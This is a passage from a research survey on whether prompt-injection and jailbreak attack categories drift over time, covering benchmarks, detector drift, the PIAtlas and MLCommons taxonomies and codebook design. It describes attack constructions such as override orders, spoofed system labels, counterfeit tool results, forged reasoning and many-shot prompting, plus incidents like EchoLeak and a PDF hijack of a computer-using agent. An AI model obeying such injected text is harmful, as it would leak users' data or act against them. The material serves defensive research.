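Chang and colleagues found the same influence in nine benchmarks for prompt injection. Most of the attacks are visible to the user, arrive in one piece, take effect unconditionally and leave nothing in the agent's memory. The exceptions come mainly from benchmarks built to study them, such as Sleeper Memory, which tests instructions that persist in memory, and StepJack, which tests attacks split across several sources. A large benchmark isn't necessarily varied. LLMail-Inject, collected from a public contest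 to attack an email assistant, has 208,095 distinct attacks but only four scenarios.

The system still limits which categories of attack a benchmark can contain. Chang and colleagues observe that anyone can encode the text of an existing attack to fill a gap in coverage, but that testing persistent memory usually requires rebuilding the agent or its environment. An agent without memory can't be used to test attacks on memory. Within these limits, researchers choose which categories to cover based on their purposes.

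### Drift without a new kind of system

If changes in systems fully explained the changes in attacks, attacks on one kind of system should stay much the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this indirectly by training a program to recognize jailbreaks and measuring how its performance changed over time. The study used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. All the jailbreaks were single messages that people had written for chatbots, and each could be used with any harmful request. None involved agents or planted documents.

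The detector was trained on the first month and left unchanged. At a setting where it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand, it missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent by the last month. The attacks had therefore changed enough in nine months to get past the detector more often, even though they still targeted chatbots.

The rate of drift depends partly on how the researchers built the data. No one had a log of jailbreaks as people used them, so they reconstructed 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from votes on jailbreakchat.com, the site that had supplied Liu and colleagues' prompts. For each day, they drew ten prompts from a pool of 76. On average, half the draws favored prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favored prompts that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They also left each prompt out until the day its votes peaked,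 so new jailbreaks probably appear more suddenly in the data than they did in practice. The reconstruction also uses popularity on one website as a proxy for actual use.

The jailbreaks also changed only slightly. When the detector retrained itself each week on its own guesses, with no new human labels after the first month, it missed only 0.3 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period. This worked only because most new jailbreaks still resembled old ones. If they had been completely unfamiliar, the detector would have labeled them harmless and then trained on those wrong labels.

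The self-updating detector did badly on attacks from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that search automatically for text that defeats a model's safeguards. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers in tests by Piet and colleagues, it caught 14 percent of those from GCG and 10 percent of those from AutoDAN. The target was still a chat model receiving a single message, but the change in how attackers found the text hurt the detector far more than nine months of drift in human-written prompts.

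A detector may miss a prompt because the wording is new, even if a human coder would put that prompt in an old category. So the study is strong evidence that the text of attacks drifts within one kind of system, but weaker evidence that the categories of attack change.

The mix of attacks can also depend heavily on which prompts researchers keep. Piet and colleagues also took some of their jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 prompts. They discarded 1,036 of these, all from the website FlowGPT, because they considered them stories written to obtain explicit content that could not be used to make other requests. Shen and colleagues had seen two new families of jailbreak appear on FlowGPT during 2023. Whether fictional jailbreaks became more common that year therefore depends partly on whether such stories count as jailbreaks.

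### Do defenses retire old attacks?

Piet and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks evolved because developers trained their models to resist the known ones. Shen and colleagues had earlier explained the decline of the original "do anything now" prompts in a similar way. If this is right, defenders and attackers both change the mix of attacks. When old attacks stop working, researchers look for others, and the categories shift even if the system keeps the same features.

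An experiment by Chang and colleagues supports part of this account. They paired each of 40 office tasks from AgentDojo with one of the benchmark's attacks and ran them on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, with no added defense. None of the attacks succeeded, and the agent completed every task. Another model then rewrote the cases so that each attack depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic, and altered the content of an answer or action instead of calling for a different tool. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. The same numbers of original and rewritten attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection.

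Each model was tested with the same agent and tools on both the original and the rewritten attacks. A team that reused the original attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved. A team looking for working attacks would have switched to the new variants, so its papers would contain a different mix of attacks from papers published in 2024. The experiment changed three properties at once, so it can't show which mattered.

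An attack can have a low success rate because the model isn't able to carry out the request, rather than because a defense worked. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that some disguised requests failed for this reason. Such attacks could start working on more capable models, as encoded requests did between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

But the shift that Iyer and colleagues measured can't have happened mainly because defenses retired old attacks. If defenses had stopped safety-bypass attacks, their number should have fallen or at least leveled off. It almost certainly rose several times over, so researchers were still finding many ways to make models produce forbidden text.

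### What would researchers publish anyway?

Researchers need new results, which are harder to find in a crowded subject. In Iyer and colleagues' records, papers introduced 11 percent of the attack-generation methods they mentioned, a group dominated by well-known techniques such as GCG, compared with 34 percent for service disruption and 40 percent for information disclosure. A researcher looking for something new would do well to move from jailbreaks to one of the smaller fields. If many did, the share of safety bypass would fall even if real attackers behaved as before.

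Changes in the systems could also explain these figures. One service-disruption attack in the corpus targets models that reason at length before they reply, making them use up to 46 times as many tokens on that reasoning while still answering correctly. Such models barely existed as products in 2023. New features also give researchers new subjects for papers, so the incentive to publish and changes in systems often shift the mix of attacks in the same direction.

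Authors may also be giving old attacks new names. Iyer and colleagues checked 76 conflicting or suspicious claims of novelty and corrected 33. Only five of those were rediscoveries that failed to credit earlier work, while most of the others were generic labels or duplicates from a single paper. Five is few among more than a thousand claims, but the check was better at catching papers that claimed the same attack than papers that had renamed one. In a separate sample of 100 attacks recorded as coming from an earlier source, 14 had the wrong source listed and another 14 were ambiguous. The records are therefore not a reliable guide to when an attack first appeared.

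Agents must account for part of the trend, because an attack counts as hijacking only if the system can act. Hijacking's rise from 5 to 16 percent means that researchers published proportionally more attacks on systems with tools. But that rise doesn't explain the whole change, because safety bypass also fell as a share of the other groups, from about 97 percent (92 ÷ 95) to about 88 percent (74 ÷ 84). Some of the information theft in those groups may also involve agents, but denial of service and attempts to extract a system prompt were possible against an ordinary chatbot in 2023.

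Iyer and colleagues' released records could narrow this down. They list the paper, category and half-year for each attack, but not the system that the paper tested. If someone added that field, they could track the mix of attacks in papers on chat models alone. If that mix stayed the same from 2023 to 2026, the overall shift would come from a growing number of papers on agents. If it also changed, defenses, incentives or new features of the chat models would have to explain that change. To tell whether the papers on agents followed real products, someone would also need to compare them with dated figures on how many people were using agents and for what.

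## Is there a stable set of constructions under the changing categories?

Damianakis and Psounis make the most developed case for a stable set of constructions in *SoK*. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injected text only by construction, and they argue that six classes cover the attacks researchers have described since 2022. If they are right, much of the apparent change comes from people re-sorting familiar constructions by how they are delivered, what they are for or how attackers find them.

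### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis asked what an attacker could change in the text, while keeping the request the same, to make a model comply. The request might be, for example, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address. They described how a model handles an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text. They offered this as a simplified account of the model's behavior, not of its internal workings.

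| Class | The model's decision | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Whether the text is an instruction, and how it ranks against others | The instruction itself | An order to disregard earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text came from | Its apparent source | A label that imitates the system prompt |
| Obfuscation | What the text says | Its legibility | A request in code or in another language |
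| Social engineering | Whether there is good reason to comply | The reason given | A claim to be the administrator |
| Scenario framing | What situation the request belongs to | The model's role or world | A persona without rules |
| Output coercion | What form the response takes | The response allowed | A required opening for the reply |

The classes divide into 34 techniques. One attack can belong to several classes because the coder labels each stretch of text by the part it changes. Claiming authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, while making the same claim with a fake system label is structural spoofing. A command with no disguise or justification counts as instruction manipulation.

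They justify the number six by showing that an attacker can change each part without changing the others. They accept that other numbers could work. Merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, they write, but would lose the difference between giving a reason and changing the situation. The case against drift requires only that some short list, whether or not it has six parts, continues to work as systems change.

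### Placing old and new categories

To test the list, Damianakis and Psounis built a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of other taxonomies onto their own. It covers 1,488 categories from 44 taxonomies published between 2022 and September 2026. Of these, 779 (52 percent) fit at least one of the six classes. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery channel or the access the attacker needs. They judged that none of the 1,488 required a seventh class.

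They also classified the attacks that seemed newest. They counted many-shot prompting as fabricated dialogue, a kind of structural spoofing, because the attacker invents earlier turns in which the assistant complied. They counted gradual escalation as commitment, a kind of social engineering that builds on an earlier agreement. They treated poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memories and injections passed between agents as new channels for familiar constructions.

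Early records offer some support for the hypothesis that the space of attacks is stable. The 20 templates in the dataset that come from Greshake and colleagues' 2023 work on indirect injection include all six classes, as the hypothesis predicts. But 20 templates from one team are a small sample, and the five from Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 program include only two classes.

Attacks on live products can be divided into classes in a similar way. In a coded set of 13 that researchers disclosed from 2024 to 2026, none used more than three classes, all used instruction manipulation, and five used structural spoofing. In October 2024, for example, the security company HiddenLayer hijacked Anthropic's computer-using agent with a PDF whose text combined encoded commands, a false claim that the agent was in a test environment, and a direct order. People attacking chatbots in 2023 would have recognized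 all three techniques.

But in their main versions, four of the 13 attacks used instruction manipulation alone. One, against the Comet browser, was a plain instruction, and the ingenuity was in hiding it behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their taxonomy identifies the mechanisms an attack uses but not where attackers put most of their effort.

### Could any attack have failed to fit?

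The coding rules assign every injection to a class. Every injection contains an instruction, so text that passes no other test is classified as instruction manipulation, which appears in 99 percent of the labeled benchmark templates. The lack of unclassifiable attacks is therefore no evidence that the list is complete. A seventh class could emerge only if someone judged that an attack worked through a different mechanism, and in the crosswalk, the people who created the taxonomy decided whether any attack did.

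The crosswalk's standard for a fit is also loose, because a category counts if at least one class applies, even if it spans several. Damianakis and Psounis spread the "prompt engineering" category from the security company Palo Alto Networks over five of the six classes, and they describe several other placements as only the closest match. These results show that the six classes cover a wide range of categories, but not that other researchers had found the same divisions. In the crosswalk, no two schemes divided construction in the same way.

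The exclusions matter more, because PIAtlas leaves out delivery, turn structure and goal by definition, and most of the categories that researchers added after 2023 concern those properties. For instance, OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection distinguishes retrieved content, tool output and persistent memory, and separates single attacks from those that copy themselves between agents. In the crosswalk, all of these distinctions fall outside the six classes, and only OWASP's distinctions between encodings and a few examples fall inside.

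The crosswalk supports a limited version of the stability claim, since it gives good reason to think that many recent categories describe something other than a new way of building text. It can't show that those categories are superficial, because the comparison left out delivery from the start. For example, PIAtlas gives a poisoned memory the same class as the same sentence typed by a user, even though only the poisoned memory can affect a conversation weeks after the attacker has gone.

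The fit is also less impressive because a taxonomy from October 2026 should be able to accommodate attacks published before then. Damianakis and Psounis say they did not begin by listing attacks and grouping them, but documented attacks were one of their three sources for the six parts, along with how developers train and prompt models and how models imitate human writing. A harder test would be to freeze the definitions and have other people apply them to attacks from 2027 onward. The taxonomy's permanent codes would help because their meanings never change.

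Their data also leave out collections made up only of jailbreaks, with no developer instructions around the harmful request. The crosswalk includes categories from jailbreak schemes, such as those of Liu's and Wei's groups, but the labeled data include nothing like Liu's 78 prompts or Shen's 1,405. Adding such collections could change the shares considerably. Scenario framing appears in 67 percent of templates in Agent-SafetyBench, the only benchmark in the data that consists mostly of jailbreaks, compared with 14 percent of benchmark templates overall.

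### One annotator

To measure the class shares, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, labeled 8,663 templates from the corpus and quoted the words that supported each label. The first author labeled 300 of these templates without seeing the model's labels or the templates' sources.

The two agreed on 97.7 percent of the yes-or-no decisions about classes. They chose the same full set of classes for 87.3 percent of templates, but the same set of techniques for only 56 percent. The class labels are therefore much more reliable than the technique labels.

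The check was careful, but its only human annotator had also helped write the definitions. It shows that the model applied the rules much as someone who helped write them would, but not that two people new to the codebook would agree. A claim about stable categories needs that agreement, because otherwise a later team could find different shares just by reading the rules differently.

Damianakis and Psounis label each turn of a conversation separately, which could hide how gradual escalation works. Their test for social engineering is whether the prose makes a claim that gives the model a reason to comply. None of the three messages in Crescendo's swear-word example gives such a reason. A coder using this test would probably label all three as instruction manipulation, and the data would not record the commitment that supposedly explains the attack.

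### New techniques within an old class

Earlier schemes named structural spoofing less often than any other class. It is a category in only eight of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare in most detail. In their crosswalk, neither Liu's nor Wei's jailbreak scheme has anything in this class, but the delimiters that Perez and Ribeiro tested in 2022 belong to it. The construction already existed when researchers were collecting prompts for ChatGPT, but they had less reason to notice text that imitated the boundary between instructions and data than researchers who studied applications did.

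The class has also gained techniques that depend on newer systems. Counterfeit tool results make injected text look like the output of a program the model called, and a chatbot without tools has no such output to imitate. Forged reasoning imitates the model's own reasoning steps. In February 2026, HiddenLayer used it against an agent called OpenClaw, in a web page that also imitated the agent's control text and a user's turn.

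The list of techniques in this class is closed only for present-day formats. Damianakis and Psounis call it closed because it covers every element that marks a speaker or a channel, but developers decide which elements exist, and they have been adding more. If developers introduced a new trusted format for messages between agents, for example, attackers could learn to imitate it, which would change the techniques in the class but not the class itself.

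On this evidence, the two hypotheses may describe different levels of a taxonomy. A broad class such as "text that imitates a trusted source" can last through many changes in systems, but the narrower techniques that testers and engineers need are more likely to change with the systems.

### What could become a seventh class?

Damianakis and Psounis would add a seventh class only if it had a new mechanism that can't be recast as a technique of an existing class, at least three independent sources, and a defense of its own. They would merge two classes if models turned out to read both parts in a single decision, or if every technique in one class could be restated in the other.

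Learning from examples is a plausible candidate for a stable construction. PIAtlas currently divides it among three classes: structural spoofing for examples with user and assistant labels, instruction manipulation for examples without them, and output coercion for a pattern that the model's answer must complete. So a many-shot prompt can change class if the attacker deletes the role labels, even though its examples stay the same.

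Many-shot prompting also seems to work differently from spoofing. Anil and colleagues found that it followed much the same power law as harmless tasks on which models learn from examples. This suggests that the attack works largely through the pattern in the examples, whether or not the model treats the invented turns as real. Chen and colleagues' defense, which adds a refused question after the attack, targets this kind of learning. Several independent teams have documented many-shot attacks.

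The obstacle is the rule against recasting a technique from an existing class as a new one. Damianakis and Psounis could say that examples are an indirect way of giving an instruction, and they already list unlabeled examples under instruction manipulation. They might then need to move labeled examples there too. Either choice would be reasonable, because the criteria don't specify how different two mechanisms must be to count as separate.

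Meaningless strings raise a similar problem. GCG, the automated search, adds characters to a request but often leaves the request itself readable. PIAtlas still classifies the string as obfuscation, which it defines as changing an instruction's form while keeping its meaning. The stated explanation is that the search looks for a string that forces the model to begin its reply by agreeing, which is output coercion. Here the coders classify a text by its appearance, even though the classes are meant to represent mechanisms. But a separate class would need its own defense, and filters for improbable text, a main defense against such strings, are already listed among the defenses against obfuscation.

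A third candidate is false information that contains no instruction. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy an item if its price falls below a certain amount, and an attacker puts a false price on a web page. The agent buys the item because it is following the user's instruction. Wang and colleagues described attacks of this kind in 2026, and the crosswalk places them under social engineering as false premises. But social engineering is supposed to give the model a reason to comply with the attacker's request, and this attacker has requested nothing. Damianakis and Psounis could instead rule that this isn't prompt injection, since no trusted instruction was overridden. That would keep the six classes unchanged, but it would exclude an attack on agents that matters little for a chatbot that can only answer.

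### The mix of constructions depends on the target

Even if the six classes last, their shares can vary greatly. Of the 8,663 labeled templates, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks and the other 4,000 came from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant. The assistant's defenses were classifiers for injected prompts, a method of marking outside text as data, a detector for changes in the model's task, and a language model used as a judge. Competitors could see how their attacks fared and adjust them.

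Damianakis and Psounis used the 300 human-labeled templates to correct the model's shares. The table gives the uncorrected and corrected shares, with 95 percent intervals for the corrected ones.

| Class | Model's labels, benchmarks | Model's labels, competition | Corrected, benchmarks | Corrected, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.2% (97.8–100) | 99.3% (97.3–100) |
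| Structural spoofing | 35.3% | 75.6% | 33.8% (30.9–36.2) | 75.6% (73.9–77.4) |
| Obfuscation | 5.4% | 68.7% | 4.6% (2.1–6.6) | 63.2% (57.9–67.7) |
| Social engineering | 29.5% | 66.6% | 27.5% (24.6–29.6) | 59.3% (53.9–64.0) |
| Scenario framing | 13.6% | 4.3% | 13.1% (11.2–14.7) | 5.3% (3.2–8.1) |
| Output coercion | 8.4% | 11.8% | 7.9% (6.1–9.5) | 12.6% (8.8–16.6) |

The largest difference is in obfuscation, which the model found in 69 percent of the competition templates and 5 percent of the benchmark templates. The model applied this label somewhat too often, so the correction lowers the competition figure to 63 percent, leaving a gap of about 59 percentage points.

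The competition's attacks also combined more classes. After correction, about 80 percent of the benchmark templates used only one or two of the six classes, compared with 25 percent of the competition templates. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks usually draw on only a few mechanisms. That holds for the benchmarks, but most of the competition templates used three or more classes.

This is likely because competitors were adapting to the defenses. Disguising text helps when a detector scans for plain instructions, and imitating a trusted source helps when the system is meant to mark outside text as data. If so, two email assistants with the same tools but different defenses could attract very different attacks, and the share of attacks in each class would vary by system even when the list of classes stayed fixed.

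The difference has other possible explanations, however. The benchmark templates came mostly from researchers who wanted reusable tests, while the competition templates came from people trying to beat one assistant. Agent Security Bench also supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and almost none of those 2,000 contain obfuscation. Without them, the obfuscation share in the benchmarks would be about 9 percent instead of 5, still far below the competition's figure.

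The competition sample covers only part of the first phase and over-represents submissions that got the assistant to call its email tool. It also combines several scenarios and levels of defense. The shares describe what people tried rather than what worked, since only 1.4 percent of the distinct submissions in the full competition dataset achieved their objective.

These results come from one competition, and Damianakis and Psounis call for others to repeat the comparison. The 13 disclosed attacks on live products don't show the same preference for obfuscation, since only one used it, or two if a documented variant counts. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier with readable prose that addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI. A stronger test would give the same attackers the same task with different defenses, then compare the constructions they chose.

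### Do the texts form natural groups?

Damianakis and Psounis also looked for the constructions in the texts themselves. They suspected that attacks with the same construction would have similar embeddings. They prompted an embedding model to represent each benchmark template's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic, then grouped the resulting embeddings by software without using any labels.

The groups scored 0.51 for agreement with the PIAtlas labels, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Sorting the templates by benchmark alone scored 0.40, because each benchmark reuses its own techniques. Without Agent Security Bench, the scores fell to 0.37 and 0.32, and the groups' advantage shrank from 0.11 to 0.05.

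A second comparison was less encouraging. On a simplified map with ten clusters, two templates that used the same techniques fell in the same cluster 98 percent of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3 percent of the time if they came from different ones. Random pairs shared a cluster 15 percent of the time. The software had grouped templates by how each benchmark builds its attacks, and had not matched the same construction across benchmarks.

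Each benchmark's wording still shapes the groups, as they acknowledge. A better embedding might separate construction from style. For now, the evidence that the six classes form a single stable classification comes from people and models applying the definitions, not from groups that software can find across datasets.

### Two older candidates for a stable core

Like PIAtlas, two schemes from 2023 could outlast changes in systems, because neither Wei and colleagues' causes of failure nor Rao and colleagues' five linguistic levels depend on how an attack arrives. Both schemes have had to cover attacks that Wei, Rao and their colleagues did not consider in detail.

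In April 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* extended Wei and colleagues' account by describing three bodies of text: everything a model reads in its initial training, the helpful responses in its safety training data, and the harmful responses in that data. Competing objectives arise where the helpful and harmful responses overlap, as when an answer is useful to the user but dangerous. Mismatched generalization arises where initial training covered something that safety training did not.

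The extension added a third cause, lack of robustness. In some areas, safety training includes too few harmful examples to make refusal reliable, so a small change to the input can get past the refusal. A fourth category covers attacks that combine causes.

This account gives a reason to expect the causes to last. Developers can usually add a new ability with data collected in bulk, while safety data takes more manual work. For example, when models learned to read images, safety training lagged behind, and attackers could put a forbidden request in a picture. A new ability can therefore lead to new attacks that have the same causes as earlier ones.

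But the scheme doesn't separate the attacks cleanly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* puts many-shot prompting under competing objectives, along with role-play and orders to ignore earlier instructions. Many-shot prompting could just as easily be mismatched generalization, since Anil and colleagues found that training on short sets of examples did little to stop longer sets from working. The scheme also has no heading for multi-turn, indirect or agent attacks, although Crescendo and indirect injection were already public.

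The added cause, lack of robustness, is also hard to distinguish from a search method. It contains GCG and many other automated attacks, which the taxonomy subdivides by the attacker's access and the kind of text produced. PAIR and TAP both use a language model to refine prompts repeatedly, but the taxonomy puts PAIR under competing objectives and TAP under lack of robustness. This seems to reflect how the researchers described the attacks more than any known difference in why models complied.

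Rao and colleagues classify attacks by linguistic level, which avoids some of these problems. The input can come from any actor in the system, so the levels apply to an instruction in an email as well as to one typed by a user. Many-shot prompting fits beside their few-shot attack at the semantic level, because examples change what the task appears to be. Gradual escalation fits the pragmatic level, which covers meaning that depends on context.

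The table compares the three schemes. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions rather than stated explicitly in the scheme.

| Attack | PIAtlas | Causes of failure, as extended | Linguistic level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompting | Structural spoofing, or instruction manipulation if the examples have no role labels | Competing objectives | Semantic* |
| Gradual escalation | Social engineering | Either original cause* | Pragmatic* |
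| Role-play typed into a chatbot | Scenario framing | Competing objectives | Pragmatic |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions, typed by a user | Instruction manipulation | Competing objectives | Semantic |
| The same order, planted in a tool result | Instruction manipulation | Competing objectives* | Semantic* |
| Counterfeit tool result | Structural spoofing | No clear place* | No clear place* |

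Most of these attacks fit into Rao's levels, but some different attacks share a level. For example, a persona that ChatGPT users shared in 2023 and a ten-turn Crescendo conversation are both pragmatic, though PIAtlas puts them in separate categories. None of the three schemes distinguishes an order typed by the user from one planted by someone else, which makes the user a victim.

The schemes also divide the same material differently. In the crosswalk, Damianakis and Psounis spread Rao's pragmatic level over four of their six classes and put Wei's causes outside construction. If attacks fell into one obvious set of natural kinds, independent researchers should have drawn similar boundaries. Their disagreement doesn't rule out a stable core, but it suggests that several lists could remain usable for years.

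## How can a codebook stay usable while systems change?

If a codebook's categories stay fixed, its maintainers can compare the attacks of 2026 with those of 2023 under the same definitions, but attacks through tools or memory may not fit any category. They can revise the categories to cover these attacks, but a change in a category's share of attacks may then come from the revision.

MLCommons chose to keep its categories fixed. Maple and colleagues published its jailbreak taxonomy as version 0.7 in February 2026, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* used it unchanged in October.

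### The MLCommons taxonomy

The taxonomy sorts single messages by how the attacker alters the prompt. It has four families, which are divided into eight categories and then into 17 narrower mechanisms.

| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning | Edits to one prompt; edits meant for reuse on many prompts |
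| Encoding abuse | Changes how the text is represented or packaged | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or play a role | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Arranges the parts of the prompt to get a harmful request through | Misleading context; requests assembled from fragments |

Each attack gets one label, for its dominant mechanism. Every split in the taxonomy tree follows one written criterion, and every mechanism has cues for when an attack does or doesn't belong. The goal is for people in different organizations to label the same prompt the same way.

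Stable labels make results easier to interpret. In version 1.0, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, averaged across the tested models. The rates for encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0 and 14.9 percent. If a later release keeps the same definition of role-play but reports a lower rate, readers can rule out a changed definition as the cause.

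A fixed list also shows which mechanisms have no results. The results cover 11 attacks, each labeled with one mechanism, so at least six of the 17 mechanisms have none. MLCommons dropped a twelfth attack because of a limitation in its automated judge, and that decision left the misleading-context category without any results.

Fixed categories don't guarantee comparable results, though. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in version 0.5, which predates the taxonomy. It warns against treating the drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all differed. MLCommons plans to change most of these again for version 1.1. Unless it also repeats some of the old tests, versions 1.0 and 1.1 will be hard to compare even with identical categories.

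It is also unclear how well coders agree on the categories. In version 1.0, nine reviewers reached a reliability of 0.88 when judging whether 40 answers were unsafe, but they weren't judging which category an attack belonged to. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train models to pass the test, which means only authorized reviewers can check the labels.

At least one boundary looks difficult to apply. Maple and colleagues want each label to depend only on what a coder can observe in the prompt, but they separate edits made by hand for one prompt from edits produced by automated rewriting or repeated testing. A coder who sees only a reworded request may be unable to tell how it was produced.

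Maple and colleagues state that the taxonomy excludes multi-turn attacks, indirect injection, attacks in other languages and attacks that mainly deceive people. These exclusions cover much of what became important after 2023. New mechanisms can be added at the bottom of the tree, but the top covers only single-turn prompts, so an attack on an agent's memory wouldn't fit at any level. Going eight months without a revision was a fairly easy test, because the scope rules had already excluded the attacks most likely to require one.

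MLCommons (2026) has promised to review the taxonomy periodically "while preserving longitudinal stability". A taxonomy based on mechanisms can cover more than single messages. Giarrusso and colleagues used one for both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, although their overlapping labels proved hard to recover.

### Coding EchoLeak three ways

EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider's email extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what different codebooks record.

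None of the ten patterns that Liu and colleagues defined in 2023 describes the email, which doesn't give the model a persona, a story to continue, a program to run, a text to translate or a special mode. A coder forced to choose might pick "assumed responsibility", because its one-line definition is loose enough to include an email that presents a task as a duty. Another might pick "privilege escalation", because the case study *EchoLeak* uses that term. But *EchoLeak* uses it for an outsider gaining access to internal data, while Liu's group used it for users who claim to lift a model's restrictions. Leaving the record blank would be more accurate than either label.

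The MLCommons taxonomy excludes indirect injections, so the email is out of scope. If a coder ignored that rule and labeled only the text, "misleading context" would fit, since the email presents its instructions as routine business. But the same label would apply if a user typed a similar pretext into a chatbot. The record wouldn't show that the attacker was an outsider, that the user was the victim or that the aim was to steal data.

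A single label based on the outcome identifies the harm but not how the attack worked. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), official records describe the EchoLeak flaw as information disclosure. A list that mixes axes splits the same incident across several entries. The *EchoLeak* case study divides the attack into six steps and matches them to five entries in OWASP's 2023 list.

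The alternative is to record each property separately. Most taxonomies already allow more than one label in some form, including 25 of the 29 earlier ones that Damianakis and Psounis compare in *SoK*. The construction labels below are theirs, and the other entries are based on published accounts of the attack.

| Field | EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Unit of coding | The whole incident, from the email to the leak |
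| Construction | Instruction manipulation and social engineering |
| Delivery | Indirect, in one email that the assistant retrieves |
| Goal | Theft of private data |
| Target | An assistant that can search a company's email and files |
| Evidence | Demonstrated by researchers, with no known use against customers |

With this record, a researcher can compare EchoLeak with chatbot attacks that used social engineering, with other attacks delivered by email, or with other data thefts. If assistants gain a new channel, the codebook needs a new value under delivery, but the construction labels can stay the same.

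Separate fields still don't record the order of events. EchoLeak had to get past a filter on incoming text, a filter on links in the answer and a restriction on outside connections. A codebook could add a field for the defenses an attack bypassed, or record the attack's stages, as Brodt and colleagues do.

### The cost of extra labels

Each additional field gives coders another chance to disagree. If coders agreed on 90 percent of labels in each of four fields, and their disagreements were independent across fields, their complete records would match about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

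MLCommons had a similar problem when its reviewers scored whether an answer treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave practical help. Reliability was 0.54 for the first score and 0.63 for the second, well below the 0.88 for the final verdict. MLCommons kept both scores because a single verdict would hide these disagreements.

It also wrote the scoring guide and the rule for turning scores into verdicts as separate documents, so it can change the rule without asking reviewers to rescore every answer.

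The same arrangement would suit a codebook for attacks. Coders would record each attack's construction, delivery, goal and target, and a separate rule would define which combinations count as, say, an "agent jailbreak". If researchers later changed that definition, they could recount the old records under the new one.

### Choosing a unit and keeping the records

A codebook should also state its unit of coding, because recoding the same data with a different unit can reveal something new. In *JailbreakLens*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the prompts that Liu's group had labeled as wholes and divided them into sentences. Three coders then sorted the sentences into eight components, such as character descriptions, limits on the reply and example dialogue.

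Only 8 of the 530 sentences in prompts labeled as character role play were dialogue examples, but they resemble the planted examples that many-shot prompting later used in much larger numbers. The ten original patterns had no category for them. Feng and colleagues could look for these examples only because Liu's group had published the prompts.

Counts based on different units aren't interchangeable. A prompt with ten sentences about one character counts once in the original data and ten times in the sentence-level data. For agents, the safest approach is to keep the whole run, including tool calls and results, and to label both the relevant passages and the run itself.

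### When to add a category

Coders also need an "other" label for attacks that fit no existing category. Without one, they may force a new attack into an old category, as could happen with EchoLeak.

Maple and colleagues don't allow catch-all categories in the finished taxonomy. This makes sense for a benchmark, since a success rate for a mixture of unrelated attacks would mean little. But while building the taxonomy, they flagged attacks that fit no branch or more than one. Researchers could keep doing this after release by labeling such attacks "other" and reporting how many there are, without calculating a success rate for them.

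Coders should also note why they used the "other" label. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of jailbreak prompts, grouped prompts that combined several methods under "hybrid strategies". Growth in such a category could mean that attackers were combining familiar techniques more often, which wouldn't justify a new construction category. Coders should therefore record whether an attack fit no category, fit several, or had too little information to classify.

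When an attack doesn't fit their taxonomy, Maple and colleagues first try to clarify the existing definitions. If that fails, they describe what is new, look for more attacks that work the same way, add a provisional branch and relabel the whole collection. They keep the branch only if it explains something the old tree couldn't. Damianakis and Psounis's criteria for adding a seventh class are stricter. Strict criteria keep coders from adding a category for every clever prompt, but they also delay new categories. In the meantime, coders can count new attacks under the "other" label.

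Maple and colleagues also have a faster route for attacks that become prominent through press coverage, use by practitioners or interest from standards bodies. This route could favor famous attacks, a bias they criticize in informal collections. But they document these sources separately, so later researchers can check how much the sources affect the results.

### Versions and recoding

The codebook needs its own version number and a log of changes. MLCommons numbers its taxonomy separately from its benchmark, so benchmark 1.0 uses taxonomy 0.7.0. Readers can see that the tests changed while the categories stayed the same. Codes should never change meaning, as some of OWASP's and Cisco's did.

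Coders should relabel a sample of old attacks with each new version of the codebook. Maple and colleagues prefer to leave old records where they are, and researchers could still do that by keeping the original label and adding a second one with the new version number. They could then report each category's share under both versions and show how much of any change came from the revision.

### A worked example

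In this invented example, a codebook has three construction categories and an "other" label, and each attack gets one label. Two coders independently labeled 200 attacks in 2023, and two different coders labeled 200 new ones in 2026. For simplicity, both coders in each pair used each label equally often.

| | 2023 sample | 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 30% |
| Override | 30% | 30% |
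| Encoding | 15% | 20% |
| Other | 5% | 20% |
| Attacks on which the coders agreed | 176 (88%) | 140 (70%) |
| Agreement expected by chance | 36.5% | 26% |
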